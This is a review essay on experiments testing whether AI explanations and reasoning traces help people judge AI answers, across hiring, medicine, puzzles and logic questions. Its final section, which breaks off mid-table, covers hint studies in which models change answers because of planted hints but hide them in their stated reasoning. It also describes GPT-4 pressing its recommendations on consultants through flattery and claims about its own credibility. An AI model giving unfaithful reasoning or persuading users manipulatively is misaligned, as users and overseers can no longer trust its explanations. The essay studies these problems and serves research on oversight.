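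Links reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, and two-sided explanations may have too, but no one-sided argument clearly did. Links and two-sided explanations both give readers information that could count against the answer. Justifying an answer doesn't call for such information, so a model includes it only by accident, as with the population of Brazil.

The experiments found different effects on d'. It seems to have fallen in the study by Marusich and colleagues, and it rose slightly or not at all with the justifications that Kim and colleagues used. It rose more with every kind of reasoning that Palod and colleagues tried, though those increases are uncertain. The differences may depend on how far readers could check the reasoning. A prediction about a student offers nothing to test, a paragraph of facts can at least contradict itself, and a derivation has steps to follow. But this pattern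 is easy to find once the results are known, and it doesn't fit well with Palod's design, because the researchers chose participants who they thought would be unable to verify the answers.

If the rise in d' with traces is real, those participants may have been reacting to signs of hesitation, such as R1's "But wait", which a justification written on request would leave out. In that case, d' should be higher with traces than with justifications of the same answers. Palod's figures fit this, at 0.57 with traces and 0.44 with justifications, but the difference is far too small to detect reliably with groups of 25. If it is real, researchers would need about 750 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it.

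## Does knowing the subject protect the reader?

An expert can check reasoning that a beginner has to trust. If reasons mislead only people who can't check them, experts should stay nearly as accurate when an AI argues for a wrong answer. But experts should accept wrong answers too if people are persuaded mainly by the presence of reasons. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, though one experiment gave ordinary people a fact the AI did not have.

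### A fact the AI lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to play hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined whom the company really hired. Participants had ten past decisions to learn from. In the first 20 rounds, both they and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw only education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI could not.

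In every round, participants decided alone, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision but got no feedback. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw one reason for it ("brief"), and a third saw three reasons ("extensive").

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, without the extra fact | Agreed with the AI, with the extra fact | Accuracy gained from the extra fact |
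|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The extra fact helped every group a lot, and reasoning reduced that benefit by between a ninth and a sixth. The effects are statistically significant but small. Agreement rose by four points, which is less than one decision in 20, and the lost accuracy is about half a decision in 20. Even that loss may be an overestimate, because the last column is a difference between two phases. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first phase, so part of the smaller gain comes from a higher starting point.

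Three reasons persuaded people no more than one did, which surprised the researchers because longer messages often persuade more. An example from the experiment suggests why. The candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief text said the company had rejected someone with the same experience and much better education. The extensive text added that the company had hired people with so little education only when they had the most experience, and that this candidate resembled others it had turned down. All three reasons are based on the same ten decisions and support the same conclusion, so the second and third added little new information.

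Nothing in the brief text is false. But among past candidates who scored 4 for education, the company had rejected two with experience of 3 and 4 and hired one with only 2, so something else must have mattered. Participants who could see personality fit could have found out what it was, but not by looking for a mistake in the reasoning, because there was none.

The texts were also tidier than a real reasoning trace. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's trace as three reasons supporting the final decision, and their prompt for the brief version prohibited conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Participants therefore saw something close to a justification, without any hesitation that might have made them doubt the answer.

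### Students who already had the right answer

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital on 15 cases each. For each case, students divided 100 points among five medicines according to how likely each was to be the right one. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, with or without an explanation, and divided the points again. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, while the students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help.

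When GPT-4o was right, students who saw no explanation put 87.4% of their points on the right medicine, and students who saw one put 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When GPT-4o was wrong, the figure was 14.3% without an explanation and 9.4% with one, a loss of 4.9 points. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the net effect of explanations is

6.3 × (1 − *e*) − 4.9 × *e* = 6.3 − 11.2*e*.

| AI's error rate | Net effect of explanations on accuracy |
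|---|---|
| 5% | +5.7 points |
| 10% | +5.2 points |
| 27% (as in the experiment) | +3.3 points |
| 50% | +0.7 points |
| 60% | −0.4 points |

Explanations do more harm than good only if the AI is wrong more than 56% of the time, assuming that students would react the same way to a more or less accurate AI. Khanna and colleagues call their result a paradox and criticise laws that require explanations in every case. But at the error rate they tested, withholding all explanations would make sense only if the errors that explanations cause were about three and a half times as harmful as the errors they prevent.

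The results are different when the students are split by whether their own first answer was right. Each cell below shows the points on the right medicine, first without an explanation and then with one.

| Student's first answer | AI right | AI wrong | Error rate at which explanations stop helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 74.6% → 88.4% | 4.9% → 3.6% | 91% |
| Right | 96.2% → 96.8% | 35.7% → 21.3% | 4% |

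Students who had started with the right answer gained almost nothing from explanations when the AI agreed with them, and lost 14.4 points when it didn't. The published averages imply that GPT-4o was wrong in about 16% of the cases where the student's first answer was right, and in about 39% of the others. At those rates, students lost about 2 points from explanations when their first answer was right and gained about 8 when it was wrong.

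Knowing the answer gave some protection against wrong advice. When that advice came with an explanation, students whose first answer was the right medicine still gave it 21.3% of their points, compared with 3.6% for those whose first answer was wrong. But wrong advice without an explanation was enough to draw most of them away from the right medicine, and adding the explanation cut the points they still gave it by two fifths. Some of the right first answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to give up. The participants were students, although the paper often calls them physicians.

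Half of the students saw advice with percentages, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced the share of points these students put on the right medicine by 6.6 percentage points, from 18.2% to 11.6%. Among students who saw a single medicine, the share fell by 3.1 points, from 10.4% to 7.3%, which was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty makes explanations more harmful. But students who saw percentages and an explanation still put more points on the right medicine than students who saw a single medicine, with or without an explanation. The figures therefore also support the reading that showing uncertainty helped students and explanations undid much of that benefit.

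Explanations were less useful to beginners in a smaller trial. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations made 111 novice medical students significantly less accurate, while correct ones produced no significant gain over no explanation.

### Lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied people with and without medical training. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or an ordinary mole. Half made a judgment before seeing an image classifier's answer, and half saw the answer first. The classifier was right about ten of the 12 photographs. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which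 for one group was written by GPT-4V.

With the bare verdict, lay people's accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the classifier was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. With the text, it rose by 13.4 and fell by 21.1. The text therefore increased the gain by 4.8 points and the loss by 6.5. These effects would cancel out if the classifier were wrong about 42% of the time, but it was wrong only one time in six, so lay people did better overall with the text. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay reader who looked at the photograph could easily agree, because the mole was abnormal.

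In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnoses for photographs of many skin conditions. Wrong predictions from the AI barely changed their accuracy, with or without explanations, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made them resilient. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without the AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. If a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, the AI would have persuaded her without changing her accuracy.

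The physicians also gained less from the text than from bare predictions (17.7 points compared with 25.8), though the difference was not statistically significant. If the text did make them warier, it may have done so even when the AI was right.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task has a similar weakness. The students were more often "deferential", defined as giving a wrong answer in every case where the AI was wrong. People who know more about skin disease will avoid that label more often by getting a hard case right, even if the AI's text persuades both groups equally.

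The best sign that the text informed physicians is that confidence and accuracy were more closely related among those who read it, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without the AI. Xu and colleagues call this calibration, but a correlation shows only that confidence rises with accuracy, not that the two match. The share of physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's text before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. However, each of the experiment's eight conditions had only about 19 physicians, so that difference amounts to three or four people.

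### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Specialists seem to have benefited from an AI's reasoning in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a brief answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis explained step by step. Radiologists who read the step-by-step version were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who read the brief answer. The ranked list improved accuracy by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

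Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. But GPT-4 itself did better when it wrote out its steps. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the brief answer and 65% with the ranked list (counting only its first diagnosis). In the case they print, a woman has a mass in her blind eye and tumours elsewhere. The step-by-step version correctly diagnosed a melanoma that had spread from the eye. The ranked list put a different cancer first and did not include melanoma, so readers of the two versions received different answers as well as different reasons.

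The extra 5 points of model accuracy could therefore explain much of the 7.2-point advantage, whose 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. The brief answers also contained some reasons. They averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step version. A fairer test would keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the reasoning.

Doctors seem to pay attention to what an explanation claims. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with an AI's help. Written explanations led to overreliance, but participants did worse when the AI was right and its explanation contained many mistakes, and they were more likely to agree with a wrong answer when the explanation was correct.

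These readers knew enough to judge the explanation, but that judgment misled them whenever a good explanation came with a wrong answer or a bad one with a right answer. Expertise can make a reader more likely to accept a wrong answer with a good explanation, because an expert is more likely to notice that the explanation is good and take it as support.

Specialists also need the evidence they normally work with. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), radiologists assessed lung nodules with help from a model that explained its predictions. The explanations made them more accurate when the model was right but could also convince them of a wrong prediction. Radiologists usually examine nodules in three dimensions, but the study's questionnaire showed them a single flat slice, so they had less evidence to check the model's explanations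 against.

In an earlier experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and others gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, which made their diagnoses less accurate. The explanations ought to have warned the clinicians, because they showed that the models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But according to Michigan Engineering, the news site of the researchers' university, the explanations did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy. The clinicians presumably knew that the feature was irrelevant, but they also had to notice it, understand that the model had relied on it and discount the prediction. Medical training may not teach people to read AI explanations in this way.

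### Proposals with no certain answer

Experience may help less when there is no way to check who is right. For *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to an early abstract, Lane's *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations?*, 72 experts and 156 volunteer screeners made 3,002 assessments of 48 entries to a health competition. They worked without AI, with only a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with that recommendation and a written rationale.

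Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the latest version of the paper, in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales followed the recommendations more often, especially advice to reject, and so turned down more projects that an independent expert panel would have passed. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the paper's term for correctly going against a bad recommendation. The abstract of an earlier version reports instead that both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening. In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving decisions beyond what bare recommendations achieved.

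The panel's verdict is the only standard of correctness here, so a "wrong" rejection means that an evaluator disagreed with other experts. An evaluator can check whether a proposal has a budget but has to judge whether it is promising, and a fluent rationale can supply that judgment. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that AI rationales influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

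### Knowledge from outside the reasoning

Knowledge clearly helped people resist a wrong answer when it gave them evidence the AI hadn't supplied, such as the personality scores in the hiring task. Forming a correct opinion in advance helped medical students only partly, and general professional standing did not reliably help. If checking the reasoning is what protects readers, the ability to prove a particular step false should matter most, but no trial here isolates that ability. The step-by-step radiology result may reflect it, but the difference in GPT-4's accuracy could also explain the result.

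Professionals can also try to get more evidence by questioning the model. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a study, "GenAI as a Power Persuader", in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how the model replied when consultants asked it to justify a claim or pointed out a problem.

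GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation, first by adding statistics and other supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. Under further pressure it combined more kinds of appeal, including claims about its own credibility. It sometimes told consultants that their assessment was correct, or admitted an error but described it as minor, so a consultant could be told they were right and still get the same recommendation.

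Walsh gives no figures for how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, so the study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of what its readers believed. It also used only one model, now old, on one task. But it shows a weakness in relying on experts to ask good questions. Every reply came from the system they were questioning, so a consultant with no other source for a sales figure could not verify it by asking GPT-4 again. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the output.

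## Do readers notice mistakes in the reasoning they are shown?

Readers who can't check an AI's answer against an outside source can still catch a wrong one if they notice a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Some experiments measure how many of an AI's wrong answers people correct, while others test how people react to mistakes planted in the reasoning.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues found that a language model's explanations helped people with law-test questions but not with visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of panels with one missing, and the solver has to work out the pattern and pick the missing panel from eight options. The participants were students with a background in science or engineering, who earned 10 Israeli shekels for each right answer.

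In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation (a written one or a heat map of the image). They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence at these three stages, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that were right was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation.

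The second experiment gave 100 students ten puzzles each, and the AI was right on six of them. Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw only the AI's answer solved 53.5%, those who also saw a written explanation solved 57.0%, and those who saw the AI's probability for each of the eight options solved 60.5%. The groups differed more in *error correction*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one. Students shown explanations corrected 16.2% of the errors and those shown probabilities corrected 37.5%, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = .055).

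Error correction is a stricter measure than correct rejection, because a student who rejects a wrong answer may then pick another wrong one. To correct an error, students had to solve a puzzle that most people got wrong on their own. The probabilities may have made this easier by showing which option the AI ranked second. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from DCNet, a program trained on such puzzles. The two groups also solved different puzzles, because the researchers picked ten for each model so that it would be right on six of them.

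*The Persuasion Paradox*, the first version of the paper, claimed in its abstract that explanations substantially suppress people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, acknowledges that the difference in recovery was not significant.

For the law-test questions, 80 students in four groups answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

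| Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by test experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT's explanations helped students accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, as we would expect if reasons help users judge an answer. The students also did better than the AI, which scored 60%. No group worked without the AI, so we don't know whether they did better than they would have alone. Students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

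Each group had only 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers, so every figure for error correction is based on 80 judgments of the same four questions. The paper also reports exactly the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so one of the figures is probably a copying mistake, and the strength of the evidence on error correction is unclear.

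### Why a logic question is easier to check

A logic question usually contains all the information a reader needs to check an answer. Suppose a passage says that every bus in a city is electric and that some of the city's electric vehicles are more than ten years old. An AI is asked what must follow. It picks "some buses are more than ten years old" and explains that the buses are electric and some electric vehicles are that old. The reader can reread the passage and see that this doesn't follow, because the old vehicles might all be vans.

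If the explanation of a visual puzzle is that the number of triangles grows by one in each panel, the reader has to find and count the triangles in eight panels, remember the rule and apply it to the options. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words into shapes takes extra effort. Claude also had trouble doing this, and the researchers had to tell it how many shapes some puzzles contained.

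But the test experts' explanations were also in words and about the same questions, and they helped much less than ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's may have been more useful because the researchers requested a sentence or two on each of the four options, whereas Claude was asked only to explain its own choice on the puzzles. A student who saw a wrong answer to a law-test question could therefore also read ChatGPT's comments on the right option. Covering every option resembles the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested, and it may matter as much as the difference between words and shapes.

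### Reasoning traces on the same kind of question

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) also used logic questions from the law test, with a much larger sample, and found no such benefit. In the study, 559 American adults answered ten questions with a chatbot's help. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace before each answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten questions in every group. Afterwards, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly.

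| | Answer only | Reasoning summary | Full reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Full traces and summaries both raised trust without raising scores. Scores with the full trace were closer to five, the score anyone could get by copying every answer. About 35% of people who saw the full trace described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of those who saw summaries. Some found the full trace a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

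Fernandes and colleagues conclude that traces inflate people's confidence in their own performance. The table suggests a different explanation, since all three groups thought they had answered about eight questions correctly. People who saw the full trace overestimated their scores more because the trace had made them perform worse and they didn't realize it.

Participants were also poor at telling which of their own answers were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw only the chatbot's answer were 6.5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The gap was 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with full traces, and the differences between groups were not significant.

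Only the comparison between answers alone and summaries is unaffected by a change of model, because both came from GPT-5. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so the researchers used traces from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, whose writing may have been harder to follow. They also don't report results separately for right and wrong AI answers, so it is unclear whether people who saw the full trace accepted more wrong answers or rejected more right ones.

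Summaries did not help, so reasoning probably does not help just because a question is verbal. Summaries might have helped if they had discussed every option, as ChatGPT's explanations did in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Payment may also matter, since Cohen's students earned money for right answers, while Fernandes's participants expected a 40 pence bonus for estimating their own score correctly.

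### Planted mistakes

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which mistakes readers notice. They used moral questions that combined a picture with a short text, and had GPT-4V, a vision-language model, reason step by step about whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then planted mistakes in some of its reasoning, rather than relying on those the model happened to make.

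Suppose an AI is reasoning about a picture of a car in a disabled parking space with a permit on the dashboard. Leaving out the permit is an omission. Mentioning the permit and later stating that the car has none is a contradiction, and describing a parking ticket that isn't in the picture is an invention.

Each of 800 online participants saw one piece of reasoning and answered "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" In the table, d' measures how well people distinguished reasoning with a given kind of mistake from sound reasoning, based on the share who reported an error in each. The last column shows how many people missed the mistake and either agreed strongly with the AI's verdict or trusted it highly (at least 5 on a scale from 1 to 7).

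| Planted mistake | Participants who reported an error | d' | Missed the mistake and relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 27.5% |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 13.0% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 14.5% |

People can find mistakes when asked to look, but even then about three in ten missed a contradiction and most missed omissions. Unlike a contradiction, a missing step leaves nothing on the page to notice. Readers may also assume that the step was too obvious to mention, and Park and colleagues accept that some of the steps they left out may have seemed that obvious.

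Omissions were also the most common mistake in the unaltered reasoning of six current models. They are especially useful to an AI arguing for one side. In the hiring experiment, for example, the AI left the personality score out of its reasons.

People who noticed a planted mistake rated their agreement with the AI's verdict at 3.30 on average on the 7-point scale. Those who missed it averaged 4.08, almost the same as people who read sound reasoning (4.21). This fits the idea that a mistake lowers agreement only if readers notice it, but disagreeing could also make people more likely to report a mistake. Someone who already disagrees with a moral verdict may read more critically, or may just say yes when asked whether the reasoning contains an error.

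The direct question probably made people look harder than they would when using a chatbot. Confident wording made them report fewer mistakes.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people judged an AI's answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with a planted mistake. They accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with a mistake. Their confidence in their decisions fell only slightly, from 5.77 to 5.47 on a 7-point scale.

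Despite this result, participants may still have noticed the mistakes. In the paper's example, both versions correctly answer that Miami is not on the West Coast, though the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California. Anyone who knows where Miami is should accept the answer and ignore the reasoning. Several participants wrote that they became warier when the reasoning and the answer didn't match, but for correct answers like this one, wariness could only lead them to reject something true.

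Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tried to show in *Don't Be Fooled* that wrong reasons for a right answer can also do harm if the reader learns from them. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first classified 12 photographs with or without help from GPT-4o, whose answers were always right, and then six more alone.

| Help with the first 12 buildings | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
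|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| AI's answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

The wrong explanations described features of a different style. People who saw them were less accurate with the AI than people who saw correct ones, so the content made some difference. But they still followed the AI in 86% of cases, about as often as people who saw no explanation.

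The researchers had made sure nobody could spot the errors by looking at the photograph. People could have found them by clicking a button that showed a description of each style. A reader who wanted to learn the difference between Art Nouveau and Art Deco had a good reason to click it, but someone who only wanted the right answer could get it from the AI.

The results do not establish the abstract's claim that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own afterwards. The gap between 63.3% and 72.5% could be chance (p = .085), and people who had seen wrong explanations still did better alone than those who had never had the AI's help. There is better evidence that people who had seen wrong explanations understood the styles less well. When asked to describe each style in their own words, they scored 54.6%, which was significantly lower than the score for people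 who had seen only the AI's answers (62.4%) but not significantly lower than the score for people who had seen right explanations (60.0%).

### Following an answer without checking it

The photographs made it hard to check the AI's explanations, but people also accept answers they could check in seconds. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. The best-known question of this type says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and asks what the ball costs. Most people first think the answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents.

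In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Two thirds could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. People without the chatbot were right 45.8% of the time. People with access to it were right 71.0% of the time when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one.

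Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. This gives a d' of about 0.62, which means they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a c of about −1.14, which means they had a very low threshold for accepting an answer. Their confidence was 77% with the chatbot available and 65% without it, although half of its answers were wrong.

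Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The 79.8% probably overstates how often that happened. It counts only cases where people chose to ask the chatbot. Across all the questions the chatbot was set to get wrong, people asked it and followed its answer about 42% of the time. Nobody recorded what they thought before asking, and many would have given the same wrong answer alone, since people without the chatbot were wrong more than half the time. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. People still did slightly better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than without one.

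The experiment can't show how much the rationales contributed either, because every answer came with one. It does pose a problem for the view that all that matters is whether the reader can check the reasoning, since checking that a bat and a ball add up to $1.10 takes almost no effort. The cost-benefit account can explain why people might still not check, because someone who thinks the answer is obviously right sees no benefit in doing so. If so, readers need some reason to suspect a mistake as well as reasoning that is easy to check.

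People who trusted AI more followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often.

### What makes readers look

Designers have tried to make people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by asking them to answer first or by making them wait. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and others called these methods *cognitive forcing functions* and reported that they can reduce overreliance on AI.

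Later experiments have been less encouraging, though none isolates the effect of prompting people to think for themselves first when the reasoning they are shown was written by a language model. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants shown the full traces had to press a button to see the chatbot's answer, which was meant to make them reason for themselves first. This group did worst. But the participants rarely mentioned the button, and a reasoning trace usually reveals the answer before it ends, so the button may not have made anyone think independently.

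In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer. When the answers differed, the people least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, and the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. Answering first may protect people who are sure of their answer, but that only helps if they are right. The medical students who gave their own answer first still lost much of their accuracy when GPT-4o argued for a wrong answer.

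Another option is to hide the reasoning until the user asks for it. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, people accepted 89% of the answers when they saw the reasoning immediately, 95% when it appeared after a short delay and 88% when they had to click a button to see it. The differences were not significant, but with about 23 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reasoning on demand also relies on users to know when they need it, and most people in Kim's experiment never opened a link.

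Payment and feedback seem to help somewhat, though most chatbot users get neither. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each right answer and told them after every question whether they had been right. They report that this may partly reduce cognitive surrender, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy. A partial reduction is consistent with the effect of the larger bonus in the maze experiments. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, their experiment can't show which mattered.

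Software could also decide when a person needs to look. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a program would have done if it accepted the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever the AI's first choice was more than 10 percentage points likelier than its second, and otherwise used the student's answer. The program would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities themselves. It would have corrected slightly fewer errors than the students did (31.2% instead of 37.5%), but it would have done better overall because it accepted 95% of the AI's right answers, compared with the students' 75.8%. The calculation reused the answers of 20 students, and nobody has tested the method on a new group.

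The method also depends on the AI giving its wrong answers lower probabilities than its right ones. On the law-test questions, ChatGPT often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so a program of this kind would have missed many of its errors.

Readers may catch more mistakes when told what to look for than when told when to look. Park and colleagues tested this with AI models as the readers. Asked in general terms whether the reasoning contained an error, the models found 31% of the omissions. Given a list of possible kinds of mistake, they found 79%. They wrongly reported errors in 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases, so d', which measures how well they distinguished flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the models then reported errors in half of the sound reasoning,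 and d' was only about 1.28. That prompt had partly just made the models more likely to report errors, whether or not there were any. Park and colleagues did not test such a list with people.

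## Does the reasoning shown reveal how the answer was reached?

A reader can check every step of an AI's argument, find no mistake, and still be wrong about how the AI reached its answer. How much that matters depends on what she wants the reasoning for.

### Judging an argument and judging a system

Suppose a student copies ten integrals from a web page into a chatbot without noticing that the copied text includes the answer key. The chatbot gives ten right answers, each with a sound derivation that never mentions the key. She can verify the answers by following the algebra. But she also concludes that the chatbot is good at integrals, and when she types in ten more from a printed book, it gets six right.

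She used the reasoning both as an argument about the integrals and as evidence about the chatbot. She can judge the argument on its merits however the chatbot reached its answer, which is why Fok and Weld think faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. But the reasoning has to be faithful to be evidence of how the chatbot works, and so of how far to trust its next answer.

The two uses are harder to separate when the argument is not a proof, as with most advice people ask for. Suppose a user asks whether to take a fixed-rate or a variable-rate mortgage and mentions that she is leaning towards fixed. The chatbot recommends fixed and gives three true reasons. If it would have recommended variable to a customer leaning that way, and given three other true reasons, she learns nothing from its advice about which loan suits her. In that case, she thinks the chatbot chose by comparing the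 loans, when it followed her stated preference.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can't simply look inside a model to see what led to an answer, but they can plant a cause and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and others (2023) introduced this method. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a note attributing one answer to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

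In the version that later researchers use, a model first answers a multiple-choice question, choosing C, for example. The researchers then ask the question again with one line added, such as "A Stanford professor says the answer is A". The disclosure rate is the share of switches to A in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the line. A model may sometimes switch to A by chance, but if it does so much more often with the line than without it, the line must be responsible for most of the switches.

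Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. With potentially harmful hints, such as a line telling the model that it had unauthorised access to the answer, the rates fell to 20% and 29%. Both models still disclosed hints more often than their predecessors that did not write a reasoning trace first. Further reinforcement learning raised disclosure at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on general exam questions and 20% on graduate-level science.

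Claude's explanations were 43% longer when they left out the hint, averaging 2,064 tokens rather than 1,439. The Decoder interprets the extra length as effort spent building misleading justifications. Question difficulty could instead explain it, since Claude disclosed the hint less often on harder questions, which probably take longer to explain with or without a hint. Either way, an explanation can be long and look thorough but still be incomplete.

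### More models and other ways of counting

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so models that reason in text don't necessarily have low disclosure rates. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

The lowest rates were for hints suggesting the model had already given a certain answer (35.5%) and for hints stating the user's own opinion (53.9%). Unfortunately, these hints are also common in ordinary conversations, where many people say what they think before asking and few paste in a leaked answer key.

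The figures depend on the method used to classify the traces. In an earlier comparison, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, but a gap between 40% and 90% is too wide for the classification method to explain.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models exam questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong option, asked them to think step by step, and searched their responses for any mention of the hint. He then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. The table shows results for six of the models and the total.

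| Model | Mentioned the hint unprompted | Mentioned it when told of monitoring | Confirmed it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
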